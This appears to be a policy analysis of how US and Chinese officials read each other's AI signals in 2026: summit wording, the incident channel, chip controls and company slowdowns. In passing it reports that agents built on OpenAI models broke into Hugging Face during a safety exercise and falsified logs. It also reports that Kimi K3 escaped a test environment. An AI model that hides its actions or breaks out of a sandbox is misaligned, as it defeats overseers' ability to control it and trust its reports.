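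The pledge's narrow wording may be deliberately ambiguous, especially since Chinese and American experts mean different things by "human control" of weapons, but only the drafts could confirm that. It is just as possible that both governments wanted a narrow promise and understood it the same way.

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. They say each government already intended, for its own reasons, to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither made its policy depend on the other's. This fits what is known of American policy. It is plausible for China, because a centralised leadership has strong reasons to keep that decision to itself, but it remains an inference. They also overlook the wording, which changed a good deal between Seoul and Lima.

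Neither government offered inspections or faced a penalty for breaking the pledge. It is still fairly believable, because either government would gain little by secretly letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The evidence gives no reason to think either was insincere. But since neither has much reason to break this pledge, it is weak evidence that either would keep a promise it had stronger reasons to break, such as one about AI-enabled hacking.

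Washington and Beijing also attached different importance to the pledge. Sullivan called it a foundation for work on nuclear risk and AI safety, though he was careful not to predict further steps. An American who heard only the word "foundation" might have expected China to enter nuclear negotiations next. But in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) predicted that the two presidents would still avoid the subject.

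Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election, would carry out the agreement. "No, obviously not," he replied. He later told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to continue the AI dialogue but that they had not seemed particularly interested.

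## The 2026 summits: two governments' accounts of the same agreements

Trump met Xi three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. In September, shortly before the Washington summit, their trade negotiators held the Trump administration's first AI dialogue with China. The two governments' separate accounts of the results differ by a single noun on some items, but only the American side has described an agreement on military AI.

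Both governments issued official lists for the Washington summit. The American list is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. The Chinese list, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains eight results. The accounts of the Shenzhen summit are harder to compare because the Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), while the American account consists mainly of what Trump and Bessent told reporters.

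| Meeting | Subject | American account | Chinese account | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Government talks on AI | Bessent expected a safety "protocol" | The presidents agreed to hold a dialogue | Chinese announcement; American remarks |
| September talks | Incident line | Officials announced the plan before the summit | On the ministry's list after the summit | American remarks, then both lists |
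| Washington, September | Dialogue | "SI Dialogue", next exchange "by November 2026" | "AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November 2026" | Both lists |
| Washington, September | Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Both lists |
| Washington, September | Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American choice | American list; Chinese remarks |
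| Washington, September | "Strategic stability" | Agreed | Agreed | Both lists |
| Shenzhen, November | Military decisions | Humans must be involved | Xi wants AI under human control | American remarks only |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails" | Trump says he and Xi agreed on them | Xi wants coordination on safety risks | American remarks only |
| Shenzhen, November | Action plan for "strategic stability" | Not in Trump's or Bessent's reported remarks | Agreed | Chinese text only |

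### Beijing and the September talks

On 14 May, during the Beijing summit, Bessent said that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Five days later, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue, but Xinhua did not report him mentioning a protocol. A protocol would normally contain agreed procedures, while a dialogue only requires people to meet. The Chinese description was closer to what the governments had agreed by September. But Bessent may have been describing what he hoped the talks would produce, so this is not good evidence that he misunderstood his hosts.

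Bessent also told CNBC that the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". American viewers may have found this reassuring, since it implied that Washington was not negotiating out of weakness. A Chinese official could reasonably have wondered whether Washington would end the talks if China caught up.

Reuters reported in July that Bessent would lead talks before Xi's visit to Washington. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the delegations to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. If they agreed on any definitions, the Chinese list does not include them. Roytburg (2026) reported during the summit, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that the talks had taken place. By then American officials had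 already announced plans for an incident line, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

The Chinese also expressed concern about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint. In Geneva in 2024, the Americans had been the ones who wanted to discuss extreme risks. The Chinese concern may have been sincere, because American AI agents had by then broken into websites in other countries. It was also a convenient argument against an administration that disliked regulation, and Singer's summary does not show which motive mattered more.

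Trade negotiators led both delegations in 2026, Bessent for the United States and He Lifeng for China. At the Geneva meeting, a diplomat had led the Chinese delegation and technology policy specialists had led the American one. The change made it less likely that either side would misread the other's choice of leader, but it also made the officials who bargain over tariffs responsible for AI safety, which makes it easier to link the two issues.

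### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

On 22 September, the day before Xi's visit began, Trump announced that his administration would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. He thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound "fake". After his talks with Xi, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. The White House then went further, stating in its fact sheet that the two leaders had agreed to use the term, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) and CBS News reported.

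Reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about this on 26 September. A spokesperson replied that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that Xi liked the name, and added that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus" as the technology developed, which would be an odd proposal if the presidents had already reached a consensus two days earlier.

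A government that respects another government's term accepts that the other will use it, but does not promise to use it too. China's list of results, published on the day of the spokesperson's reply, has "AI" wherever the American list has "SI", and Xinhua was still writing "AI" in its account of Shenzhen two months later. The distinction resembles the one the United States drew in 1978, when it acknowledged a Chinese position without endorsing it, but this time China drew it.

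Trump's statement that Xi "seemed to like" the name is an inference from Xi's behaviour. If Xi was only being polite to his host, Trump misread him. The ministry's reply suggests he did, but only indirectly, since Xi could have praised the name in private without wanting Chinese officials to adopt it.

The White House's stronger claim may have been an exaggeration for readers at home rather than a misreading. The sentences about the dialogue and the channel are almost identical in the two lists, apart from the noun and the choice between "by" and "in" November. The delegations probably drafted them together and let each side use its own term. If so, the American drafters knew when they claimed an agreement that China had not adopted "super intelligence".

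On 20 November Trump was still telling reporters that Xi liked the term, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese reply had avoided embarrassing him and may have been too polite to work as a correction.

The name could cause trouble in a warning about an incident, because specialists already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. Alexandr Wang, head of AI at the American company Meta, used it in that sense in an essay on 22 November, and a member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, responded by calling for a ban on "artificial superintelligence", according to VOA. Trump's administration uses nearly the same word for the whole technology, including ordinary chatbots. The usual Chinese translation, *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), has the specialists' meaning.

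If an American company lost control of an ordinary AI agent and Washington sent Beijing a notice of an "SI incident", a Chinese duty officer who translated the phrase literally might think that an American laboratory had built a superintelligence and could not stop it. If the agent had shut down a hospital in Shanghai, an American officer who knew the specialists' meaning might decide that the agent was not a superintelligence and send no notice. Chinese officials, whose own text covers "AI incidents", could then take the silence for concealment. Neither mistake has been reported, and a sentence stating that "SI incident" and "AI incident" mean the same thing would prevent both.

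The two governments openly differ about the name, but neither appears to care enough to argue over it. Trump probably mistook Xi's courtesy for approval. The remaining danger is that officials who were not at the summit will have to interpret "SI" during an emergency.

### A channel for undefined incidents

Both governments committed in writing to "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but they did not publish a definition of an incident. As late as 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that week that Trump and Xi were supposed to work out the details in Shenzhen, but Xinhua's account of their meeting does not mention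 the channel.

Even specialists who want the channel to succeed expect it to handle different kinds of incidents. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Kyle Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

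Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Triolo's trigger would cover such an intrusion, but Chan's might not, because nobody was hurt and no essential service stopped. If Chinese officials had Triolo's trigger in mind and American officials had Chan's, the Chinese would expect a call that the Americans saw no reason to make. The Chinese would then have some reason to suspect a cover-up, even though the Americans were following the agreement as they understood it.

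The governments seem to have left the word "incident" vague because they announced the channel before settling how it would work. There is no sign yet that the ambiguity was deliberate. If each government now assumes that the other shares its threshold for what counts as an incident, they will have misread the agreement, but neither government's threshold is public.

According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, and ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports faster work on military crisis communications. If a software fault sent an American drone off course, Washington could report it through either the military channel or the AI channel. If it used only the AI channel, Chinese commanders might conclude that the Pentagon was avoiding them, when an official had simply picked the channel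 that seemed to fit.

### Where the dialogue is supposed to lead

The dialogue has the same purpose in both lists, "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Bessent suggested that future sessions could cover protocols on uncontrollable AI agents and on the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway for global AI for good and for all", and repeated that Beijing wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance.

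American officials reject that goal. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has said the dialogue must not drift into global governance. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen, hours before meeting Xi, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

This is a real disagreement, and each government has stated its position too plainly for the other to have missed it. The wording of the agreement may also be deliberately ambiguous. "Exchange views" commits nobody to a particular next step, so Chinese diplomats can describe the dialogue as a contribution to global governance while Americans describe it as a bilateral arrangement. The two governments knew enough about each other's aims that they could have chosen the phrase for this reason, but it is also common in diplomacy. Only the drafts would show whether the negotiators had tried and abandoned something more specific.

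The governments are also vague about when the dialogue meets. "Next exchange" in both lists implies that the September talks were the first, but Yeni Şafak, citing the American administration, described the November talks as the inaugural session. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a separate session. The specialists may have met without publicity, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. The missing announcement does not prove that one side lost interest.

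### Human involvement in military decisions

Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on CNBC on 20 November, after returning from Asia, and his wording changed during the interview. He first said that Trump and Xi agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later, as quoted by The Straits Times, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

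Xi's published remarks are broader than any of these and do not mention armed forces. According to Xinhua, he said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The table applies each wording to three hypothetical cases in which nobody approves the machine's choice.

| Wording | A ship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile | Drones choose their own targets in an attack that a general ordered | An AI system starts a bombing campaign |
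|---|---|---|---|
| Humans involved in "any military decisions" (Bessent) | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| No "major military operation" launched without a human (Bessent) | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| AI "always remains under human control" (Xi) | Depends on the meaning of "control" | Depends on the meaning of "control" | Not allowed |

The word "involved" is also ambiguous. A person who designed the ship's gun or switched it on that morning is involved in some sense, so even Bessent's broadest wording might allow the gun.

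Bessent probably meant the narrower version. American policy already permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and he gave no sign that Trump had agreed to change it. The narrower promise would be easy to keep, since few governments would want a machine to start a war. But it would do little about the danger that Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, described to VOA. He said that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would still be "involved" in such a decision, but might only approve what the machine proposed.

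It is harder to tell what Xi thought he had agreed to. Xinhua presents the sentence about human control as something Xi said, but elsewhere in the same article it reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Chinese officials choose such wording carefully, so the difference suggests that Beijing did not want to present human control as a new joint commitment. The presidents could have put such a commitment in writing, since on the same day they and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons had also appeared in both governments' summaries.

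The Americans may have misread Xi, hearing a promise about military operations when he was repeating his usual line about human control. Xi may instead have agreed to more in private than Beijing wanted to publish, perhaps because the Chinese armed forces had not approved any wording. Or Bessent may have understood Xi but made the result sound firmer than it was, since he was presenting it as one of the trip's major achievements. The public evidence is not enough to show which explanation is right.

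Trump's comments suggest that the conversation was not very detailed. He told NBC that he and Xi thought some guardrails for the technology would be good, at least on a minimal basis. When asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ: Μιλήσαμε με τον Σι για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He was talking about guardrails in general, not military decisions in particular. But if the two leaders also never discussed what the military understanding meant, its ambiguity would not count as deliberate, because they could not both have known that they understood it differently.

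Suppose the Chinese military later holds an exercise in which drones choose their own targets. An American official who remembered the phrase "any military decisions" might accuse Beijing of breaking its word. Chinese officials could truthfully answer that the drones operated under a commander's control and that China had never published a promise about them. The Americans could cite only a television interview with their own Treasury secretary.

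### "A constructive relationship of strategic stability"

This phrase comes first on the Chinese list, and the White House used it too. The two countries agreed to build such a relationship "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Chinese officials trace the idea to the Beijing summit in May. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the September wording enriched the vision the two leaders had set out there, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, from the Los Angeles Times' China Watch supplement, which the newspaper's own reporters did not write.

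To an American arms control specialist, "strategic stability" suggests nuclear weapons. In its narrow sense, it means that neither of two nuclear powers would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. The Chinese phrase covers much more. Xi explained in Washington that cooperation should be the mainstay of the relationship, with competition kept within proper limits and differences managed, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*.

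Wang defined the three supporting words for Chinese journalists at the end of the visit, as reported in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*:

- Respect means respecting each other's sovereignty, territorial integrity, social system and core interests.
- Fairness means cooperating for mutual benefit, settling differences by consultation, and not pursuing "unilateral absolute advantages".
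- Reciprocity means that the two countries are equal in sovereignty, that neither bullies the other, and that each addresses the other's concerns.

Chinese officials regard Taiwan as a core interest, so Wang's first definition gives Beijing a way to bring it into almost any discussion. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University made this connection after the Shenzhen summit, when he told Global Times that American handling of Taiwan "bears directly on strategic stability". The second definition matters more for AI because, if Washington had accepted it, an American policy of staying as far ahead as possible would break the agreement.

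There is no sign that Washington accepted it. The title of the White House fact sheet calls the relationship "fair and reciprocal", words that Trump had used in 2025 for a plan to match other countries' tariffs. On 10 November, Bessent described his aim as a constructive relationship "on the basis of balance and reciprocity", which leaves out respect, fairness and strategic stability. An American trade official probably takes "reciprocity" to mean comparable market access, while Wang probably takes it to mean equal status. The Commerce Department's new chip rules, issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting, also fit the American usage better than the Chinese one.

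This is the most likely case of deliberate ambiguity in the 2026 record. Wang published his definitions as soon as the visit ended, and American officials were already saying openly that they meant to keep their lead in AI. Each government could therefore see that the other meant something different by the phrase, and neither withdrew it. It is still unknown whether the American negotiators had considered the Chinese meaning before they accepted the words. If they regarded the sentence as a ceremonial opening to a list of trade results, they misread its importance to Beijing, much as Solomon said Americans misread Chinese statements of principle in the 1970s.

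The ambiguity may not last. According to Xinhua, the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for building the relationship. The plan will have to name specific actions. If a Chinese draft listed restraint on chip controls, Washington would have to say what it thinks "strategic stability" requires.

### What each side concluded about the other's aims

Trump drew two different conclusions about China in September. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." The same month he said the Chinese "want to stop our progress".

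Trump's earlier remark does not fit China's published position. Xi had called that summer for more laws, technical monitoring and early warning systems for AI, and in Washington he said that AI development must always remain under human control. If Trump meant, and believed, that Beijing shared his dislike of new rules, he misread Beijing. But "exactly where it is" could also have meant that each country should keep making its own rules, which is closer to what China accepts in practice. Trump may also have been telling Americans that the summit would not produce any regulation.

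The later remark has more support than first appears. Under Wang's definition of fairness, neither country should seek an absolute advantage, and because the United States is ahead, this would mainly affect American companies. Trump could reasonably infer that Beijing wants the American lead to shrink, but that is different from wanting American progress to stop. Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, which suggests that he wanted access to American technology at least as much as a slowdown. Judging from public statements alone, Trump's inference looks exaggerated but not baseless.

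Chinese observers had to interpret an American position that seemed to change within a day. On 19 November Trump opposed "globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit, and Fox News reported that he said he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. On 20 November he announced, without giving details, that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because super intelligence might be "too super".

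These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump objects mainly to rules made by international bodies but is willing to make some with Xi alone. A Chinese analyst who heard only the speech to the Asia-Pacific leaders might have concluded that Washington had ruled out any joint limits, while one who heard only the news conference might have expected a negotiation to begin soon. Both would have treated one remark as a settled policy, which Washington may not have had.

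Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, considered the remarks together and told Global Times that the United States seemed to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. This matches Bessent's public statements that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to maintain their lead. Cui is not an official, and his reading does not show what Xi's advisers think. But it is one of the few Chinese inferences from 2026 that outsiders can check against an American statement of intent, and it appears to be correct.

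As of 5 December, neither the guardrails nor the military understanding has a published text. Trump and Xi have another chance to produce one at the G20 summit in Miami later this month, which both intend to attend, according to the Chinese list. Even a short Chinese statement repeating Bessent's words about major military operations would show that Xi had agreed to them.

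## Signals sent outside the talks: export controls, domestic rules and company pledges

American and Chinese negotiators spent only a few days together in 2026. For the rest of the year, each government had to judge the other by its export rules, its domestic regulations and the behaviour of its companies. Such acts usually require a greater sacrifice than a remark at a summit, but the sacrifice alone does not show what the actor wanted.

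### American chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, citing national security. Chinese officials and scholars call this containment. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that three successive American administrations have differed in emphasis but have all treated China as their most important competitor in AI.

American chip policy has swung. In December 2025 Trump announced that his administration would license sales of the H200, a powerful chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sullivan called the decision "nuts," according to Brookings. In May 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told NBC that it would be "dumb" to sell such technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead, according to Fudan University's assessment of the Beijing summit. By November, Bessent was saying that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s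 because they were trying to build their own chips, The Straits Times reported.

The export controls are costly because they keep American suppliers out of what Brookings calls the world's largest chip market. A Chinese official can safely conclude from this that Washington cares a great deal about its lead, but not what the lead is for. A government would give up the sales whether it feared Chinese AI weapons or wanted to stop China from growing richer.

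Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. If no lead would be enough, Chinese officials have reason to expect the export controls to last, even if nobody in Washington has decided that they should.

The rule of 16 November 2026 extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a Chinese company. This applies worldwide. The rule also requires licences for the most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department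 said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

In June 2026 the department had used the same legal power, export controls, to make the American company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare. A Chinese analyst could conclude from the order that Washington and Anthropic do not always want the same thing. But the order also shows that Washington can overrule the company, so the analyst might instead suspect that Washington approves of whatever it leaves Anthropic free to do.

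### The distillation accusation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

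During talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium discusses a newer Chinese argument that banning distillation would be an unfair trading practice and proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. Neither argument is a denial that Chinese companies distil American models, and the two governments mostly disagree about whether doing so is wrong.

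American officials may also misjudge the importance of distillation. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If it is only one factor, officials who consider it the main one will underestimate Chinese laboratories. They might then mistake an offer to exchange testing methods for another attempt to copy, even though the Chinese testers had something of their own to contribute.

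The accusation committed Washington to little. American agencies promised no particular penalty, though they would lose some credibility if the evidence turned out to be weak. A ban on the accused companies' models would be a more informative signal to Beijing, because American users would lose access to those models.

### Anthropic's slowdown as seen from Beijing

On 12 September, four days after the accusation, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he also wrote that how long a slowdown could last depended on the American lead over China's Communist Party. He wanted tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation to protect that lead.

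The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The Global Times was right that Amodei wanted to hold Chinese developers back, as he had stated this openly. Its claim that the safety argument was a disguise is much weaker, because Amodei also asked American companies to slow down, and his own company later did.

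Some observers abroad then misread the Chinese response as a rejection of any cooperation on safety, as Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) recount in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*. Sheehan and Zhuang found that the attacks in official statements and editorials were overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others had described China. In the wider Chinese technology and policy community, they found scepticism about a slowdown but not outright rejection. Some influential people told them privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier AI and interested in slowing it.

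The foreign ministry's remark about "fearmongering" also had a narrower target than many headlines suggested. According to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*, a journalist had asked the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether China's AI industry threatened the United States. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) likewise treats the remark as a reply to the demand for curbs on China. The next day, Guo called on governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards" against AI getting out of control, as quoted in Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). By the end of the month, Xi had agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. This is fairly good evidence that commentators misread the remark. The American officials preparing the dialogue evidently did not think Beijing had ruled out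 cooperation.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if its security and safety work is not ready. Smaller research projects continue. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. As a trial, it will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help improve the next one.

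Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, which sounds like a serious sacrifice. But Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. A Chinese analyst who agreed would see six weeks as little more than a gesture. The reassigned staff are a better sign of sincerity than the dates, because a company that had fallen behind schedule could also announce a delay.

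Anthropic said the delay was meant to protect its models from theft and make them behave as intended. It did not present the delay as an offer to Beijing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues would rather the United States pause, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. They complain that Amodei hardly mentions international coordination.

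There is no sign that Chinese officials took Amodei's essays or the delay as restraint by the United States. In September Guo referred to remarks by "some in the US AI industry", a phrase that separates the industry from the government. According to Xataka, two senior Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong responded to the slowdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI as company proposals. Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, said development comes first. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace, with compulsory incident reporting as in civil aviation.

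China had good reason not to treat company restraint as a concession by Washington. Trump had dismissed the fears behind it and had not told anyone to slow down. Another American company could also use the six weeks to catch up with Anthropic.

### Chinese safety rules and tests

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued under the guidance of its internet regulator, has treated loss of control as a possible future danger since its first version in September 2024. The 2025 revision added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. Under these, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the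 final say over an agent's decisions.

A third version of the framework appeared on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay. The regulator was probably keeping to its yearly schedule, since the earlier versions also came out in September, but somebody in Washington could easily have taken the new one as a reply to the essay. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported.

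In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed voluntary commitments through a state-backed industry alliance, promising among other things to test their models for dangers. Like most voluntary promises by American companies, these are weak evidence of what the companies will do unless someone checks whether they comply.

American analysts disagree about what this shows. Singer thinks China's concern about AI risk is real. He cites Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks, and wrote in May 2026 that the recognition of such risks was "no longer one-sided". Schaefer also thinks China takes AI risk seriously, but says it will not accept that its own progress is the problem. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* puts more weight on diplomacy. In that account, Beijing is trying to redefine AI safety because leaving the definition to Americans would give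 up an advantage in the contest of ideas. *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) describes others in Washington who doubt that talking to China will achieve anything unless Beijing is desperate. They would probably see Chinese safety language as a way to gain time.

China's fear of AI may be genuine and still differ from America's. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that foreigners could use AI for disinformation, cyberattacks and espionage, and named Anthropic's Mythos among the dangerous models. In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing worries more immediately about people using AI to tear society apart than about AI killing everyone. An American delegate would be wrong to hear Chen's warning as agreement about runaway AI, or to conclude that the risks he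 described aren't real.

The binding rules are stronger signals than the frameworks because complying with them takes Chinese developers time and money. They are good evidence that Beijing wants to keep AI under control at home, but not much evidence that it would accept joint limits with the United States, since a government that only wanted obedient companies would impose much the same rules. Shanghai AI Lab's tests are similarly weak evidence that it would hold back a dangerous model, because any developer would want to know what its models can do.

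### Open model weights

Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, contrasts this cheap and open approach with that of American companies that keep their weights private and charge for access. Chinese companies also present openness as a safety measure, because defenders can inspect and adapt the models. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports their argument, because the platform investigated it with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

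Many Americans find this more dangerous than reassuring. Anyone can modify an open model and pass it on with little oversight. A company can withdraw a closed model from its customers, as Anthropic had to in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. In August, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 also got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' article on China's preparations.

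A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back and gives up some income from selling access. Publishing is therefore good evidence that the company wants other people to use its models, but poor evidence of caution, because a careless developer would publish too. Some of the people involved clearly believe in openness for its own sake. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in September that the most advanced AI should be cheap and available to everyone, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

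Openness serves China's commercial and national interests by bringing it customers and influence. About 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium podcast. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's policy and, judging by COVID-19, expects that Beijing would close access rather than tell others what had happened. If so, Washington might see Chinese companies stop releasing weights before it heard anything through the incident channel, and would have to guess why.

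### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay under the name Qing Yuan on the problems of governing AI globally. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website republished the passage on 27 November.

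*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It adds that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Some Chinese developers are heading towards the kind of AI the essay warns about. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

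The rest of the essay matters more for the talks than the sentence foreigners quoted. It blames "individual countries" for repeated rounds of export controls, which it says have damaged trust and held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. It then recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. An American official who had seen only the warning about human survival might expect Chinese delegates to want to discuss runaway AI. If they proposed disaster relief instead, the official might think Beijing had changed its mind or had never meant the warning, when the delegates could be following the essay's advice.

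Publishing the essay in *Qiushi* constrains the Party a little, because officials who later dismissed the danger would be contradicting its own journal. But the Party could publish a different line next year without facing voters or inspectors. The essay is better evidence that Chinese officials may now discuss extinction openly than that they will accept a particular limit.

### A country as a single actor

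Chinese political analysts often look for a coordinated American plot and miss the conflicts among Americans, according to a ChinaTalk article. This is the clearest documented case of treating a divided country as one actor, though the article describes a general habit rather than a particular decision. Its author also met a well-travelled Chinese AI specialist in Seoul who asked "It's this straightforward?" because he could hardly believe that Amodei supported export controls simply out of conviction about democracy.

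Fudan's assessment of the Beijing summit may be a milder case. It groups American moves to restrict chipmaking tools with a report that Anthropic released during the meeting and Rubio's remarks afterwards. It is reasonable to discuss them together because they all favoured limits on China, but it would be a mistake to conclude that somebody had coordinated them.

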